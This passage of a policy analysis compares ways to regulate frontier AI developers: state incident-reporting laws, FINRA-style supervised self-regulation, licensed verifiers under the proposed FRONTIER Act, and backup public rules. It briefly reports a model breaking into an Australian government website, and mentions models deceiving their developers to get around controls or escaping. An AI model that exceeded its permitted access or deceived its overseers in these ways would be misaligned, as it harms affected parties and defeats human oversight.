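A private body would probably have a larger advantage in revising its text. Under California's law, the Department of Technology will review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Dangerous models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train would stay outside the law until legislators acted. The EU partly solves this problem by letting the Commission classify a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. New York's office can change reporting rules but not which models the statute covers.

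### Do officials know enough?

The reports go to state agencies that specialise in other fields: California's emergency services office, Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency, and New York's financial regulator. Their staff can check whether a company filed a report on time, but few of them are likely to know whether its test for biological weapons was any good.

Some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI, the federal government's specialist body, has too few resources. If so, that is at least as good a reason to increase its funding as to have SAFA run its own tests. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and Congress could fund testing in the same way. If ten developers split a hypothetical annual budget of $50 million equally, each would pay $5 million, or 0.0125% of revenue for a company that earns $40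 billion. Because the charge would be compulsory, a developer couldn't withhold its share over an unfavorable finding.

Developers will know more than officials about their own models for the foreseeable future. More funding won't close this gap immediately, because government salaries rarely match those at AI companies and good evaluators are scarce. But part of the gap exists because nobody can make developers share what they know. The Commission can demand information and examine models, so it can learn things that a better-educated official without those powers never could. Australia plans to have a regulator enforce the rules and its AI Safety Institute supply the technical knowledge.

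The argument from ignorance also applies more to some duties than to others. It takes rare expertise to write a reliable test for deception, but not to require a company to report a break-in within three days.

### The Australian breach as a test of the reporting rules

In September 2026, OpenAI told Australia that a model had broken into a government website in June. California's law might not have produced an earlier warning. Under that law, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, unless a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into private files without hurting anyone might not qualify.

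Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to notify California rather than the victim. California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. New York's office will be able to share reports with a broader group, "other governmental entities", but the state defines an incident the same way California does. A near miss that would interest every other developer could go unreported in all three states.

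Australia's plan responds to this gap. The government accepted the 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach. According to Piper Alderman, these include considering time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. Companies might also have to report events that an ordinary data breach law doesn't cover.

The review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which would restrict how regulators could use a company's own report against it. This should produce more reports, especially of mistakes that outsiders would never discover, but it could also let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting its mistakes promptly. The government's announcement of the new law didn't mention this protection.

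### What a mandate adds to borrowed text

The state laws accept the developers' frameworks largely as they are, but they cover companies that don't want to take part. MultiState counted Meta, xAI and the three founders of SAFA among the developers that New York's bill would cover, whereas Meta would probably be outside SAFA's first round. The laws also stop a developer from abandoning its framework entirely and make it unlawful to mislead the public about whether it follows the framework.

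SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on their response. SAFA could write similar promises into its contracts, but an employee who wasn't a party to the contract would find them harder to enforce.

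Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. Officials will publish anonymous totals instead, and California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027. A hospital may learn from these totals that developers reported four incidents, but not which model it should stop using. Some of this secrecy is justified because attackers could use a detailed report to repeat the incident. But a state could name the model without revealing the method.

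### How a mandate can fail

Weak enforcement is the most immediate risk. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the penalties for breaking a framework, and victims can't sue under these laws. An attorney general who is busy, short of expertise or friendly to the industry could leave a strict framework unenforced for years. Illinois's annual audits should make such inaction more embarrassing, but they won't force the attorney general to bring a case.

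Legislators can also weaken a law before it takes effect. New York dropped its ban on releasing certain models, Illinois delayed its audits, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Mandatory rules still give the public some protection, because no developer could have made any of these changes alone or in secret.

Federal action could also displace the state laws. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to take control of AI regulation from the states. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override one, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law.

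A strong federal law could replace the state laws with little loss of safety, and would spare developers from reporting the same event several times. All three states already let developers meet incident reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, once state officials have approved it. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal system for its whole Act if that system included independent audits. But if Congress blocked the state laws and left the subject to SAFA, American law would no longer require the developers to have safety frameworks.

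## Can an industry standard work if a public authority stands behind it?

If Congress overrode the state rules, it could let an industry body write the standards and give a public agency the power to reject them, so that developers wouldn't be left to supervise themselves. American securities law has worked roughly like this since the 1930s. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that SAFA's founders reportedly took as their model, is based on that law.

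### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit company. It writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as Congress later amended it, gives FINRA's system four features that a private club can't create for itself:

- Membership is compulsory. With narrow exceptions, a firm can't trade securities for the public unless it belongs to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that dislikes the rules can't resign and carry on.
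- FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment. Most take effect only if the SEC approves them.
- The SEC can add to, delete or change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
- A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The government therefore decides who must join and has the final say on rules and penalties. The industry pays for FINRA but holds only a minority of its board seats. The SEC also inspects FINRA and brings its own cases against brokers. This is much closer to the active supervision that the Supreme Court required for North Carolina's dentists than anything reported about SAFA.

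### The Nasdaq scandal

Federal supervision didn't prevent a serious failure at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers.

At the time, dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. If a dealer quotes only even eighths, the gap between the buying and selling prices is at least 25 cents a share, instead of a possible 12.5 cents. That could cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares an extra $125. Newspapers reported the findings that May, and dealers in several of the largest stocks started using odd eighths almost at once.

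The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers and had let them influence how it regulated. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and it separated its regulatory arm from the market.

The SEC had approved NASD's rules throughout, but two academics, not the SEC, exposed the problem. They were able to because dealers' quotes were public. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable data on how it tests its models, so a supervisor that missed a similar failure at SAFA would be less likely to learn of it from outsiders. The SEC's powers mattered more after the discovery, when it could impose reforms that dealers could not avoid by leaving the association.

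### A constitutional limit

Under the Constitution, a private body may help enforce federal law only if a government agency supervises it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA, a private body that regulates brokers, had tried to expel a broker through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm might go out of business before the review finished.

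The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers alone. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025. But if Congress made SAFA membership compulsory, a court might well require government review before SAFA could force a developer out of the market. A voluntary SAFA would avoid this problem because it wouldn't exercise government power.

Without the SEC and the statute, FINRA would be a trade association. Based on the reports so far, SAFA has none of the four features that make FINRA a regulator. Companies could stay out or leave, no agency would approve or change its standards, and a developer it punished would have no public body to appeal to. 李 reported that the founders want SAFA to have more power to act than the Frontier Model Forum, but this power would have to come from contracts.

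### Letting private verifiers compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed instead that the government license private regulators. It would set the outcome it wanted and license only regulators that could show they could achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that proved too lax.

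Supporters now call these bodies independent verification organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by one of the idea's originators, compares their work to a crash test. A verifier judges whether the product is safe enough, while an ordinary audit checks whether the developer kept its own promises.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed different parts of this idea, and legislators later amended both. The early text of SB 813 let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection against injury lawsuits. The early text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept complaints about them. Enrolment is a much weaker check than a licence, because the public can see who the auditors are but not whether they are competent.

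### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
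| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The tiers are meant to spare start-ups. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill targets only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no framework, auditor or verifier, even though thieves could still steal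 its model and its agents could still escape.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The state laws have no such minimum requirements. The official could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

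To get a licence, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Once hired, the verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators.

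The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a loose test. In the earlier example, a company's risk of catastrophe had an expected cost of $20 billion a year. That company would pass if the verifier accepted that its model brought benefits of $100 billion a year, even if it had refused to spend $2 billion a year to halve the risk. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution worth its cost.

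A bad report also has weak consequences. The developer must say how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must say whether that is enough. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to file reports or misleading the Under Secretary. It doesn't clearly penalize a developer that replies truthfully and on time that it won't make the changes. The public would see a redacted version of the report, which might embarrass the company into acting. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

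### Will verifiers compete to be lenient?

Fathom expects competition to improve verifiers' methods. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients also cites an advantage of using the industry's specialists, who have more capacity than the government. But verifiers would compete to give developers what they want, which may be a quick, cheap and favourable report. Factory owners in Gujarat got such reports from auditors they chose and paid themselves.

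The threat of losing a licence counteracts this pressure, but its strength depends on how closely the supervisor is watching. As an invented example, suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay it $20 million a year, and an honest bad report gives it a 50% chance of losing one of them, an expected loss of $10 million in annual fees. If the supervisor catches a lenient report, the verifier loses its licence and all $60 million, so leniency pays if the chance of being caught is below one in six. A verifier with only one client has just $20 million to lose, so leniency pays if the chance is below one in two. Only a handful of developers would need a verifier, so many verifiers would have very few clients.

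Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The SEC began registering the agencies in 2007, under a law meant to improve their work, but that was too late to affect those ratings. The case is therefore stronger evidence against letting sellers choose who rates their products than against licensing the raters.

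The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat sent a second team to repeat measurements. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. The Act could easily go further and have the Under Secretary assign verifiers, with developers paying into a common fund.

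Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on licensed verifiers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this immunity is that no sensible organisation would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt it. That concern is reasonable, but with this immunity the most a verifier could lose for ordinary negligence is its licence. The bill does not protect developers in this way.

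### Too few verifiers, or too weak a supervisor

Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, yet most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for or with a developer. Reading the requirement strictly could leave almost nobody qualified, while reading it loosely could let in firms that depend on the industry. A shortage of verifiers could also delay the bill's main safeguard, because developers need a verifier only from a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients, and the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

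The supervisor could also be weak. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary's office a long list of duties but establishes it in a single line of the definitions. The bill's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to separately fund the experts who judge verifiers' plans and check their results. Without those experts, the Under Secretary might have to trust whatever the verifiers reported, in which case a licence would mean little.

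### Emergency orders and the state laws

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

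The fine for defying an order could be $10 million a day, or $300 million for a month. That is less than the $500 million that skipping a month of safety work was worth in the first section's example. But people who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, and managers would probably fear prison much more than the fine.

The bill would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That should make improvised orders like the one that froze Anthropic's models in June less likely, though an administration could try to give a different reason.

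The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The federal rules would be better in some ways. They would cover "loss of control" of a model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI might have had to report June's breach in Australia within 72 hours of learning about it, although to the US government rather than Australia's. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, so enforcement wouldn't depend on one official.

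However, the change could leave developers with no legal duty to follow a framework for most of a year, unless a court decided that existing state laws could stay in force. The override has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

### Where the federal proposals stand

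LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. One cosponsor wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September, adding provisions on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI supports the bill's independent assessments but hasn't endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

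Some legislators would rather have the government examine models itself. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced with Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model for 30 days before release, or 60 if the agency needed longer. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. The bill would replace the voluntary access of up to 30 days in an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June, after dropping a more ambitious draft.

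The NSA would decide what to test and whether a developer had done enough, so verifiers couldn't compete by being lenient. The weakness is that a developer could release its model without review if the NSA had too few staff to meet the deadline. The reviews would also focus on cyberattacks and weapons, and would come too late to prevent harm during development.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. Anthropic's earlier framework would cover any developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. It would therefore cover a developer that spends heavily on research but has few sales, which the upper tiers of the FRONTIER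 Act would not.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would find it harder to stop a model because the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. That would protect developers from a politically motivated order, but it would also slow the government down when delay could be most dangerous, unless the judge could act within hours.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Who can stop a model | Position in late 2026 |
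|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Verifier licensed by Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July, in committee in September |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | NSA | NSA's recommendations are generally binding before release | Introduced in November, sent to two committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator registered with Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft, not introduced by early November |
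| Senate talks | Not settled | Not settled | Draft under revision in September |

In the Senate talks, Republican majority leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that the drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

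None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any that doesn't pass before January will have to start again in the new Congress, where Lau and colleagues estimate Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, so the bipartisan bills have an advantage if Trump remains opposed to mandatory rules. It is unclear which committees would handle the bills. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it could reduce their authority.

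### Turning a private standard into law

Congress could also let SAFA write its standard and then decide, in public, whether to make it binding. Electricity regulation adopted this approach after a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. An industry council had already set voluntary reliability standards for power companies, but investigators found that the Ohio utility at the centre of the blackout had broken several of them. In 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable.

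An industry-funded body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, still drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether each one becomes binding. It can reject a draft or order the body to write a standard on a neglected subject, but it can't write the text itself. In 2007 it approved 83 of the first 107 standards and required improvements to 56 of those. A company that breaks a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

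Review of this kind needn't be very slow. In April 2013, gunmen damaged transformers at a substation in California. The following March, FERC gave the industry body 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and approved one that November. Eleven of the 19 months between the attack and the approval passed before FERC gave the order. Nineteen months is still a long time for AI, so a law might let urgent standards take effect provisionally while the agency reviewed them.

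Under this design, companies supply the technical draft and the agency decides whether it becomes law. An agency without expertise might approve a weak draft, as the offshore drilling regulator did when it copied the oil industry's standards. FERC also cannot write its own text, so it could have to choose between a poor standard and none. An AI agency should have the power to write a replacement.

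### A public rule that takes over if the standard fails

Legislators could instead leave the standard voluntary but set a target and a deadline. European carmakers made a deal like this in 1998, when they promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission had said it would propose a law if they failed. They failed, and in 2009 the European Union adopted a limit of 130 grams, to apply fully by 2015, with fines for companies that exceeded it.

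The average fell below 130 grams by 2013, two years early, which suggests that the law achieved what the promise hadn't. But the average was measured in laboratory tests, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between laboratory tests and real driving grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Much of the apparent improvement therefore didn't occur in real driving. A binding target gives companies a stronger reason to game the measurement, so whoever sets the target also has to control the test.

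The carmakers' deal also shows the problem with having no replacement ready. The EU spent ten years finding out that the promise had failed, and then had to write a law. For AI, Congress could pass the backup rule in advance and set a deadline of a year or less. The rule would then take effect automatically unless an agency found that every developer above the threshold had joined, that independent testers had full access, and that a second team could reproduce the testers' results. This would reverse the burden of proof in consumer product law, where the regulator can't act until it shows that an industry's standard is inadequate.

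Such a target must be something an agency can check within months. The absence of a catastrophe wouldn't suffice, because there would probably be none for years whether the standard worked or not. The agency might hesitate to declare failure, since that would bring it into conflict with the largest companies in the industry. Under an automatic rule, inaction counts against the companies, which is the rule's main advantage over an ordinary threat to legislate.

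### The designs against the six requirements

The table covers both ways of backing a private standard together because, in each, a public agency judges the standard. The column on verifiers describes the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it.

| Requirement | Consortium without a supervisor | Supervised self-regulator, like FINRA | Licensed verifiers | Private standard with public review or a backup rule |
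|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate level | Members decide | Agency can reject or change the rules | Verifier applies a loose test | Agency can refuse a weak standard or bring in its own rule |
| Full coverage | Only those that join | Every company the law names | Only the largest developers need a verifier | Every company the law names, once the rule is binding |
| Independent checking | Depends on who appoints auditors | By the self-regulator, with the agency watching both | Outside the industry, but the developer chooses and pays | Depends on the law |
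| Costly breach | Expulsion, if the contract allows it | Fines and loss of the right to do business | Daily fines, but no clear penalty for ignoring advice | Legal penalties once the rule is binding |
| No loosening by the companies alone | Not met | Met | Partly met, since developers still write their own frameworks | Met once the rule is binding |
| Information for the public | Members decide | Rules and many penalties are public | Redacted reports | Drafts are public, but results depend on the law |

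The supervised self-regulator does best on coverage and penalties, and licensed verifiers would give the closest view of what happens inside a company. Congress could combine the two. SAFA might draft the tests, and an agency might approve them and assign verifiers to apply them. This would keep the developers' technical knowledge while letting someone other than the developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

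All of these arrangements depend on a supervisor that can recognise a bad test and is willing to reject it. The nuclear operators' institute had an experienced licensing agency behind it, and the SEC was four years old when Congress assigned it to supervise associations of securities dealers in 1938. For AI, Congress would have to build up the supervisor while the private body was writing its first standards.
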